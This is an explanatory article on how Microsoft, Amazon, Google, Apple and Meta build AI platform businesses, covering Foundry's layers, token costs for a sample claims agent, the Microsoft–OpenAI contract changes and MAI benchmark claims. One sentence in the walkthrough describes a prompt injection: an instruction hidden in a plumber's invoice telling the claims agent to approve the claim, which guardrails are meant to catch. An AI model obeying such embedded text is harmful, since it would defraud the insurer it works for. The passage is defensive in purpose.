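# AI platform strategy: how large technology firms build developer ecosystems around frontier and small language models

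## What is an AI platform, and who depends on it?

An AI platform is a product that other firms use to build their own AI products, on terms its owner sets. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each operate one; Microsoft's is called Microsoft Foundry. All three companies sell access to a catalogue of AI models, the computing that runs those models, tools for building software around them, and controls on what that software may do. A bank that wants an AI assistant can rent all of this from one supplier instead of finding the chips, licensing a model and writing the surrounding software itself.

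A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which its maker sets by training it on large amounts of text and other data. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Suppliers measure language model use in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send a request and get a result. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a database search or a payment system, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Platforms offer both frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and small language models, which are small enough to run cheaply, often on a single chip, laptop or phone.

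### Windows and its developers

Windows is a familiar example of a platform. On its own it does little that an office needs, and people bought it largely for the word processors, accounting packages and games that other firms wrote for it. Those programs relied on Windows' own programming interface and would not run elsewhere without changes. A platform and everyone who depends on it form an ecosystem. For an AI platform, the ecosystem consists of the model makers, the developers, the customers, and the resellers and consultants in between. Microsoft has about 500,000 of these resellers and consultants, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

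Developers wrote for Windows because the users were there, and users bought Windows because the programs were there. Economists call this a cross-side network effect: each group gains when the other grows. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out what it does to prices. In their basic model the owner's profit is

(u + d − c) × U × D

where u and d are what the owner charges a user and a developer each time the two deal with each other, c is the owner's cost of serving that dealing, and U and D are the numbers of users and developers who will take part at those charges. U and D multiply. A fee that drives away half the developers therefore halves the income from users as well, and it can pay to charge one side nothing, or less than nothing, and collect from the other. Operating systems are among Rochet and Tirole's own examples: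 developers get cheap tools and support, and users provide the profit.

A platform owner would like models to be plentiful, cheap and easy to swap, because models are complements to the hosting and tools it sells. Complements are goods that people use together, like cars and petrol. Suppose an insurer will pay up to 10 cents to have software read a claim, and the model costs 8 cents. The platform owner can then charge at most 2 cents for hosting and tools. If competition pushes the model's price down to 3 cents, the owner can charge up to 7 cents, or keep charging 2 and gain customers who would pay only 5 cents for the whole job.

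Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument on the earnings call that Millward reports, saying that software that picks a model for each request makes the models compete for every prompt. Large firms also give models away, which is the extreme case of a cheap complement. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the motive "strategic market openness" and expects it to last because the firms are competing for technological leadership. Microsoft's own interest is mixed, because a collapse in model prices would cost it something too. It owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model makers, and sells its own MAI family of models.

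### The layers

According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, Microsoft divides the business into a "cloud and token factory", an agent platform, and "agentic experiences". A finer division shows more clearly who pays for what.

| Layer | What Microsoft sells | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Rented computing | Model makers; firms that run their own software |
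| Models | Access to first-party models (its own) and third-party ones | Developers |
| Inference | Tokens as used, or capacity reserved in advance | Developers |
| Developer tools | Hosting for agents, connections to business systems, search over company documents, testing | Firms that build agents |
| Safety controls | Checks on inputs and outputs, identities for agents, audit records | IT and security departments |
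| Distribution | Seats and usage credits for Copilot, its AI assistant; a route to users for other firms' agents | Employers; developers |

Most of the money goes into the bottom layer. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported opening 88 data centres in twelve months and spending $41 billion on capital equipment in the last quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Microsoft designs some of the chips itself and buys the rest from suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD. In the model layer, most of the more than 11,000 models belong to others, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The clothing company Levi Strauss uses both OpenAI and Anthropic models there.

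At the inference layer, customers can pay for the same model by the token, pay more for priority, reserve capacity, or send work in batches. They can also choose to keep the processing within one region.

The developer tools include services named "IQ" that find the relevant documents, emails and records for an agent. On its spring 2026 call, Microsoft described a "flywheel" in which this store of context grows and customers' agents improve as customers use more AI. The effect may well be real, but it differs from the cross-side effect that built Windows, which gives newcomers a reason to join. An insurer's records give that insurer a reason to stay but don't help other insurers.

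Microsoft's largest starting advantage is distribution, because so many people already work in its programs. By July 2026, it had over 30 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and at its Ignite conference that November it presented Copilot as the operating system for work, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft also distributes AI through Windows. It said in November 2025 that Foundry Local, which runs models on the user's own machine, had "reached" 560 million devices within six months of its launch, though people don't necessarily use the software on all of those devices.

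*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with older computers, with the model taking the place of the processor. The counterpart of an operating system such as Windows is the agent runtime, the hosted environment that runs an agent and holds its memory, files, tools and permissions. On that reading, Microsoft wants to own the runtime and treat models as interchangeable parts, the way Windows treated chips from Intel and AMD. Nadella said in July that in the company's new system "every model is substitutable". The analogy is loose here, because two processors that follow the same specification give the same answer to the same instruction, but two language models often respond differently to the same prompt, so a developer who swaps one for the other has to test the agent again.

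### One request from start to finish

Suppose an insurer's developers have built a claims agent on Foundry. The insurer and its token counts are invented, but Microsoft either announced each part in November 2025 or described it in a product post the following summer.

A claims handler at an insurer opens Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, and asks an AI agent whether a policy covers a burst pipe. She is signed in with her work account, and the agent has its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, so the insurer's security staff can limit which records the agent opens, much as they would for an employee.

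Before her message reaches a model, it passes through guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block, change or flag inputs and outputs. They should catch, for example, an instruction, hidden in the text of the plumber's invoice, to approve the claim. The message then goes to a model. The developers may have chosen it in advance, or they may use a model router, which picks a model for each request.

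The runtime then sends the model about 6,000 tokens: the agent's standing instructions, the handler's question, the claim form, and descriptions of the available tools. The model can't access the policy database directly, so it produces a short structured text, say 200 tokens, that names a tool and a policy number. After another guardrail check, the runtime does the lookup through one of more than 1,400 connectors to business systems such as SAP and Salesforce. Every tool description uses tokens, so Foundry's toolbox feature sends only the tools a request needs.

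The lookup returns 3,800 tokens of policy wording, and the runtime calls the model again. This second call includes everything from the first, plus the tool request and its result, for a total of 10,000 tokens. The model writes an 800-token answer that points to the relevant clause, guardrails check the answer, and the handler reads it in Teams. The platform logs a trace of every step, so if the answer is wrong, a developer can see whether the error came from the lookup or from how the model used the result.

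The insurer's bill for this claim covers 16,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In Microsoft's summer post, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three OpenAI models on offer, is listed at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the claim would cost 11 cents. It would cost 4.4 cents with the mid-range Terra, at $2 and $12, and less than half a cent with Luna, the cheapest. For 100,000 claims a month, the totals would be $11,000 for Sol, $4,400 for Terra and $440 for Luna. Hosting and document search cost extra. Storing the repeated first part of the prompt for reuse would lower Sol's cost to about 9 cents per claim, because those tokens are discounted by 90% when they recur.

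Some of these features are more finished than others. The November 2026 list in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) shows voice agents and controls on an agent's outgoing network traffic as generally available. The router's new automatic mode is still in preview, and guardrails with a customer's own rules are open only to invited testers.

### Where the comparison with Windows breaks down

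An extra copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing to sell, and heavy users cost it no more than light ones, so c in Rochet and Tirole's formula was close to zero. Each claim that the insurer's agent reads takes up time on an expensive chip, so c is well above zero and the total cost rises with use. This cost is partly visible in Microsoft's cloud business, where gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell to 65% in the quarter to June 2026. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the fall to AI infrastructure and heavier product use, but also to a shift in sales towards Azure, the company's rented computing, so AI explains only part of it. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that capital spending rose to $45.2 billion in the next quarter.

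Pricing has changed to reflect these costs. When extra use costs the seller money, a flat fee per user is risky because the heaviest users can cost more than they pay. Microsoft added usage-based charges to several Copilot products during 2026. From 1 December, it switched them on by default for small and midsize businesses on its Copilot Business licence, with a standard limit of 4,000 credits per user per month that resellers can set to zero, as Millward describes. Nadella justifies metering by saying it ties spending to the value agents deliver. That may be so, but a seller with rising costs per use would want to charge for usage anyway.

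The platform's suppliers are also its competitors. The insurer could buy the same GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, and Foundry's list prices included discounts that OpenAI had announced on 30 July. Software firms in the 1990s also sold directly to users, but the buyer of a Windows word processor still needed Windows, whereas a firm that calls OpenAI's API doesn't need a Foundry account. The firm may still be paying Microsoft indirectly, since OpenAI rents Azure machines and ChatGPT uses Microsoft's web search service for agents. On the July call, Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from outside the frontier model companies. The remainder, more than $21 billion, came from firms that supply Microsoft's catalogue, compete with Microsoft, or do both.

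If the model is available elsewhere, the platform owner has to win the customer with something else, which is probably the main reason these firms bundle the layers. For example, an insurer can get the model from its maker, but it does not come with Teams, the staff's existing sign-in or the audit records that the insurer's compliance department already uses.

### How big Foundry is

All the figures for Foundry come from Microsoft. CIO Dive reported in October 2025 that Foundry had 80,000 customers, including 80% of the Fortune 500. By July 2026 it had 100,000. A Chinese transcript of the October 2026 earnings call, 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026), puts the number above 120,000. In the same transcript, Foundry's revenue grew by more than "three times" in a year, which in translation could mean that it tripled or quadrupled. In July, Microsoft had said that revenue "more than doubled".

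Customer counts are a weak measure, because they treat a firm trying out one chatbot the same as Telefónica, which is building agents for its network operations on Foundry. A better measure is the number of customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year, which quadrupled in the year to July 2026. A trillion tokens cost $2 million at Terra's input price. Microsoft now gives a dollar figure for Azure as a whole, $33.17 billion in the quarter to September, up 48% on the year before. For Foundry, it has given growth rates and customer counts. These don't show how much of Azure's growth comes from firms building on the platform and how much comes from firms that simply rent the machines.

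## Which models does a platform company build, buy or host?

A platform company can train its own models, license models from another company (often one it has invested in), or host other firms' models and earn money when customers use them. Microsoft does all three, and the balance has shifted considerably since it first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

Training costs are mostly fixed. A firm pays for chips, data and researchers before it has any customers, and it has to keep paying because rivals release better models every few months. Whether training pays off depends on how many tokens the models handle. Suppose it costs $2 billion a year to keep a family of models current, and each million tokens they handle saves the firm $1 in supplier fees. (Both figures are invented.) The firm breaks even at two quadrillion tokens a year, which is what 2,000 of Microsoft's trillion-token customers would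 use. A firm that already owns a busy coding assistant or office suite can supply much of that volume itself, so it makes sense to train models for those products first.

A firm can get a strong model sooner by licensing one than by building one, and the maker bears the risk of failed training runs. But the firm then depends on the maker's schedule, and the maker may start selling to the same customers. Owning a stake in the maker partly offsets these drawbacks, since the investor gains when the maker grows. Cloud companies also have another reason to invest, because model makers spend much of the money they raise on computing, so some of the investment comes back as revenue.

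Hosting costs the least and is the easiest to undo. Either the platform runs the model on its own machines, or the maker runs it and the platform handles the sale. In October 2026, for example, a version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself became generally available with billing through Google Cloud, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). The weakness of hosting is that competitors can host the same model.

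### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Other developers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft got the underlying model to build into its products. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). In return, Microsoft could use the GPT models in its Copilot assistants and was the only large cloud company that could sell access to them.

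Under the licence, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft could then have lost access to later models, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Microsoft's main AI products therefore depended on a supplier whose board could cut off future models, and Microsoft had limited freedom to prepare a replacement.

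OpenAI's need for computing power was the first strain on the arrangement. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Azure and that the contract ran to 2030. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now rent new capacity elsewhere, as long as Microsoft had the chance to supply it first.

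The two companies rewrote the contract in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at about 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The new contract required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would have rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but any model it built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology had to stay under a computing limit until someone declared AGI.

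Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in the same deal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders, meaning services contracted but not yet delivered, reached $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. This worried some investors because OpenAI was still losing money.

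### The amendment of April 2026

The October terms kept OpenAI's API on Azure but let OpenAI sell other products on any cloud. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would be the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a product for building and managing teams of agents, and that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips. The deal tested the October terms because agents depend on repeated calls to a model, so it is hard to say whether Frontier counts as an API. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the announcements did not change those terms. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but did not go to court.

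On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter by amending their contract again. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. The amendment also changed the payments between the two companies, as the table shows.

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
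| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | To 2030 | To 2032 for models and products; exclusive until AGI | To 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's new computing | Microsoft may supply it first | No such right; OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
| Share of revenue | Each pays the other | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

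OpenAI must still release its products on Azure before offering them on other clouds, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what a product needs. Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley paraphrases it as unable or unwilling, which would release OpenAI more easily. The difference could matter for a product designed around another cloud's chips or agent software. Outsiders can't tell which reading is correct because Microsoft has published only a summary of the contract.

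Microsoft lost the exclusivity that had set Azure apart, but in return OpenAI's payments to it no longer depend on whether anyone declares AGI. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, so the published terms suggest that using an OpenAI model in Copilot costs it little beyond the computing. Microsoft has no comparable licence for Claude, so it presumably pays Anthropic to use it. If so, replacing Claude with its own model saves Microsoft a supplier's fee, while replacing GPT saves money only if its own model is cheaper to run.

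### OpenAI and Anthropic spread across the clouds

The day after the exclusivity ended, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), citing CNBC. Amazon added the models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to Amazon Bedrock, its counterpart to Foundry. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes this as the first time Amazon's customers could get OpenAI's most advanced models there. By 1 December, when OpenAI (2026) announced a wider partnership, Bedrock customers could use OpenAI's frontier models and try a hosted service for OpenAI agents in public preview. They could also buy the business version of ChatGPT through Amazon's marketplace.

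OpenAI says its models have grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, after less than six months on the platform. Growth from zero is always fast at first, so this is little evidence of how much customers use the models or whether they have moved work away from Azure.

Google followed on 21 October, when OpenAI announced that its models and Codex would come to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue. Fried (2026) stressed the competition between the two firms in her headline, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*. Google had been renting machines to OpenAI to run ChatGPT since 2025, but selling OpenAI's models was new. On 29 October the models were still in private preview, available only to invited customers.

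The billing terms help explain why a customer would buy OpenAI's models through Google rather than directly from OpenAI. Large customers often promise a cloud company a minimum spend over several years in return for a discount. Under the terms in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), purchases of OpenAI's models count towards that minimum. For example, suppose a retailer has committed $10 million to Google but is on course to use only $8 million. If it buys $2 million of GPT use directly from OpenAI, it pays $12 million in total, because it still owes Google the shortfall. If it buys the same use through Google, it pays $10 million.

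Anthropic had been selling its models through other companies' clouds for longer, starting with Amazon's in 2023 and Google's soon after. Amazon and Google also invested in Anthropic. In September 2025 Microsoft began letting Copilot customers choose Claude for some tasks, with the requests going to machines outside Microsoft's own environment. That November, Microsoft, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia announced a larger deal, which added Claude to Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, with the option of contracting for up to a gigawatt more.

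Anthropic's commitment to Azure is at least six times Microsoft's investment in Anthropic. Microsoft's deals with OpenAI are similar but larger, with OpenAI committing to $250 billion of new Azure purchases and Microsoft investing $13 billion. Such deals are attractive to the cloud company as long as the model maker can pay. If the model maker's sales or fundraising falter, the cloud company's stake loses value and its order book shrinks at the same time.

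Having Claude in the catalogue also made Microsoft less vulnerable to an outage, a price rise or a weak release at OpenAI. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI by working with Anthropic, "which arguably is the industry leader now".

### Microsoft's own models

Until 2026 Microsoft's own language models relied heavily on other firms' work. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, a method called distillation, and adapted its MAI-DS-R1 from a model by the Chinese firm DeepSeek. In June 2026 it released seven models under the MAI name. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, the division that makes them, described the aim as "long term self-sufficiency" in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026).

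The main release was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in text before answering. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token, so running it takes much less computation than its full size suggests. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) makes three main claims about the model's quality.

The first concerns coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to change real software so that a set of tests passes, Microsoft says its model matches Claude Opus 4.6. The model directory LLM Reference lists its score as 52.8%. Opus 4.6 was four months old by then, and Microsoft took its rivals' scores from their own published reports, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

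Microsoft's second claim is that its model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students, against 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for Opus 4.6. The exam has 30 questions over its two papers, so the lead over Sonnet is less than half a question. Microsoft has elsewhere published a score of 95.9% for the same model and exam.

The third claim rests on human judgement. The data company Surge had professional raters compare answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model wrote them, and they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft helped build the evaluation. LLM Reference describes the win as narrow and adds that the model lost to Opus 4.6. Microsoft describes the result against Sonnet as parity in the same place where it gives the lower exam score.

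*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the model trailed rivals in Microsoft's own tests of graduate-level science and agentic coding. It found no independent evaluations at the time. It also questioned how "clean" the training data was. Suleyman describes the data as appropriately licensed, but Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after filtering. Microsoft also took 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that gives its users no rights to the pages it stores.

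Microsoft's change of direction more plausibly stems from the October 2025 contract, which freed the company to pursue AGI independently, than from the April amendment. The same article links the change to the amendment, but the model came out on 2 June, five weeks later, and training a model of that size takes much longer. Microsoft may have started some of the work even before the October contract.

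Microsoft's claims for its smaller June models were mostly about cost. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) reports that MAI-Code-1-Flash beat Haiku, Anthropic's small model, on all four coding benchmarks that Microsoft ran, by 16 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Suleyman described the model more modestly as "comparable to Haiku but cheaper". For the image model, he cited a higher score than Google's Nano Banana Pro on Arena, a public site where people vote between the outputs of two models. Microsoft doesn't run Arena, so this score is better evidence than the coding benchmarks, though votes for attractive pictures don't measure coding or reasoning.

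#### The November models

Microsoft released seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. In *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, Smith (2026) interprets the launch as a bet that most software teams need affordable models more than they need the best one.

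The quality figure is an average over four public benchmarks, which Microsoft ran through its own GitHub Copilot command-line tool. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists the result for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
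| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

MAI Code 2 wins two of the four benchmarks and loses badly on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex work across a whole code repository. Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned the model for scientific research or for agents that work alone for very long periods.

Much of MAI Code 2's price advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol comes from a temporary discount. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, reports Microsoft's average cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. But MAI Code 2 is half price until 17 May 2027. At full price, a task would cost about $0.62. That is still only 10% of the cost of Opus 5.5, but the saving against GPT-6.1 Sol falls from about 60% to about 19%.

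Microsoft says the lighter MAI Code 2 Flash costs 65% as much as GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, but this again includes the discount. At full price, which is double, Flash would cost 130% as much as Luna. Flash passed an average of 61.0% of the tests, against Luna's 55.1%, but these averages cover only three of the four benchmarks, excluding FrontierCode.

Whether the gap in quality matters depends on how much a failure costs. At current prices, Opus costs about $6 more per task than MAI Code 2. If Opus succeeds on 2.1 more tasks in every hundred, a customer pays about $286 for each extra success. On work like SWE-Atlas, where the gap is 14.4 points, each extra success costs about $42, assuming those tasks cost about the same as the average. An hour of a software engineer's time often costs more than $42. So MAI Code 2 looks like good value for routine changes, but the more expensive model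 could easily be cheaper overall for difficult work across a large codebase.

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have checked these results in the days after the launch. Aleinikov found no entry for MAI Code 2 on Artificial Analysis, an independent index of models, and TrustList's *MAI Code 2* found no outside test either. The benchmarks are public, though, so others can repeat them.

A few days later, Suleyman gave a different measure for MAI-2 Base, an in-house Microsoft model. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token; lower scores are better. Suleyman said MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set in logarithmic form. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and its newest models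 below 0.8. On this measure, Microsoft was close to the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol but behind OpenAI's best. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools, so the score is evidence that Microsoft can train a strong starting point, but it doesn't show that the finished product will be as good.

Microsoft also still uses competitors' models. Its Decision-1.1 model, which makes quick choices such as sorting or routing requests, is based on Google's open-weight Gemma 4, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. Adapting weights that someone else has published is a cheap fourth way to get a model.

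### Where Microsoft's models replace its partners'

Microsoft has started with the products that use the most tokens. It added MAI-Code-1-Flash to every tier of GitHub Copilot in June, and has offered MAI Code 2 to paying subscribers since November. The cheaper Flash model is also available to free and student accounts, according to 吴. Those accounts bring in no subscription income, so cutting the cost of a request from eight cents to five reduces Microsoft's loss, at least at its promotional price.

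Microsoft is also putting its own models into Office. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that MAI-Image-2.5 went into PowerPoint in June, with OneDrive to follow. Microsoft has also trained an MAI model specifically for Excel. Suleyman says it matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 there and is up to ten times as efficient, but he didn't publish the test behind that claim. The claim is easier to believe than one of general parity, because a model for one program can work without most of a general model's knowledge.

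Microsoft can add its MAI models to a product without replacing a partner's models there. Copilot customers can still choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new model in the menu may get little use. The share of requests that MAI models answer, especially the share that Microsoft sends to them by default, would be a much better measure of replacement than availability.

Microsoft also sells MAI models outside its own platform, through services such as OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, and lets developers tune their weights. Selling elsewhere spreads the fixed cost of training over more volume. It also means a developer who likes a Microsoft model doesn't necessarily need Foundry to use it.

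### What the other firms do

Amazon's position is closest to Microsoft's, but Amazon never had an exclusive frontier model to protect, and it built Bedrock as a broad catalogue from the start. It committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and later planned a much larger investment in OpenAI. Its own Nova models have mostly competed on price. If customers move from Claude to GPT on Bedrock, Amazon still sells the computing and owns part of the company they move to. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon also launched an open-weight model and a new chip at its re:Invent conference in December 2026.

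Google builds its own frontier models, the Gemini family, and also hosts rivals' models. Because Gemini keeps it near the frontier, Google can host OpenAI's models without depending on them. It is also bringing them into its coding tool, Antigravity, and its Gemini Agent. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, describes this as letting customers choose the right model for each job. Google may lose some Gemini use this way, but it earns money from customers who would otherwise have gone to Azure or Bedrock for GPT. Google also gives away the weights of its Gemma models. The drawback is that competitors can build products on them, as Microsoft did with Decision-1.1.

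Apple sells access to people's devices and has no cloud catalogue like those of the other three. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple would base its next models, including those for a new version of its assistant Siri, on Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in a US court case. The two payments cover different things, but they suggest that control over what a billion people see first can be worth far more than a very good model. The deal is risky for Apple because Google also makes Android, the main competitor to the iPhone's software.

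Meta went furthest in giving models away. From 2023, it released its Llama models with downloadable weights, free for nearly all firms, though those with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that this cost Meta little because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta earns its money from advertising, and cheap models that outsiders improve would lower its costs.

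Meta did not keep to its policy of publishing model weights. In July 2025, after Llama 4's disappointing reception, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research lab, without the weights, and said that it hoped to open later versions. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for caution. Meta probably had a commercial reason too, since it was now spending far more on each model and competitors, including DeepSeek, had learned from its published weights. Developers could keep using the Llama versions they had built on, but they could no longer count on Meta for a free successor at the frontier.

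| Firm | Main source of models | What it earns from | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's under licence, Anthropic's and others' as host, and a growing share of its own | Cloud computing, office software, Copilot seats and usage | Weights of its small Phi models |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI and many others, plus its own Nova models | Cloud computing, retail and advertising | Weights of the model it launched in December 2026 |
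| Google | Its own Gemini models, with rivals' models beside them | Advertising, cloud computing, subscriptions | Weights of its Gemma models |
| Apple | Google's Gemini under licence, plus its own small models | Devices and services | Use of its on-device model, free to app developers |
| Meta | Its own models | Advertising | Weights of the Llama models; a free assistant |

Each firm gives away something that helps it sell what it charges for. Meta's case also shows that a firm can stop doing so when its costs or competition change, because a licence for one model doesn't oblige the maker to publish the next.

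### Why did they all move to many models?

The companies say customers demanded choice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the deal with Google would put his company's models "where customers are already building", and Kurian also talks about choice. Both had something to sell, so their statements are weak evidence. The purchase commitments are better evidence, because they give buyers a financial reason to want every model on the cloud they already use. A leaked OpenAI memo from April 2026, quoted by Windows Central, called customer demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering". The memo is also better evidence than the public statements because OpenAI wrote it for its own staff, although internal memos can also be meant to boost morale.

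The timing of Microsoft's model additions supports the same explanation. OpenAI's exclusivity restricted only where OpenAI could sell, so Microsoft was free to host other makers' models. It added Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, Mistral's models in 2024, and xAI's and Anthropic's in 2025, all while it was still the only large cloud offering GPT. Microsoft would have had less reason to add them if an exclusive model had been enough for its customers. But it may also have done so because it wanted cheap, interchangeable models or feared depending on OpenAI.

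Customers also seem to want a few particular models, and most of the thousands of others in a catalogue may matter little to them. 凤凰网, citing data from the corporate card company Ramp, reports that most business spending on AI goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was growing at an annualised 82%, compared with 42% for Microsoft's cloud and 37% for Amazon's. Google Cloud could not yet sell OpenAI's models at the time.

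The rival explanation, that the suppliers outgrew exclusivity, fits OpenAI's side better. Microsoft gave up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's new computing capacity in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October, but kept its exclusive right to sell the API until April 2026. OpenAI needed more computing capacity before it got more sales channels. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about Microsoft's ability to supply enough of it, and OpenAI was already renting from Google in 2025. Once Amazon was offering $50 billion as well as chips, a contract that kept OpenAI's main product off Amazon's cloud would have been hard to sustain.

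OpenAI also had more bargaining power by then. It was worth about $500 billion in October 2025 and was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion a year later. But Microsoft gained from the April deal too. An exclusive right is worth less when a rival's model is as good, and Wes Miller, another analyst at Directions on Microsoft, called the end of exclusivity partly a "mutual acknowledgement" that neither company was clearly in the lead any more.

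The two explanations mostly apply to different decisions. Platforms widened their catalogues early, probably because customers wanted more choice and the platforms wanted to avoid dependence. OpenAI then spread to other platforms when it needed more computing and more buyers than Microsoft could provide, and it hoped to reach customers who didn't want to leave Amazon or Google. Anthropic never agreed to sell through only one platform. It took money from both Amazon and Google and sold through both, which suggests that a supplier with two eager investors could avoid exclusivity even when it was small.

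Customers' buying decisions would be better evidence. If many firms moved spending away from Azure before April 2026 because it lacked a model they wanted, or refused to buy GPT because they would have needed an Azure account, then customer demand was the main cause. If they bought more of everything once it became available, the suppliers' need for computing and reach explains more. The cloud companies and OpenAI have the sales records that would show which happened, but they have published only growth rates and selected customer stories.

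## How are models run for many customers, and who pays?

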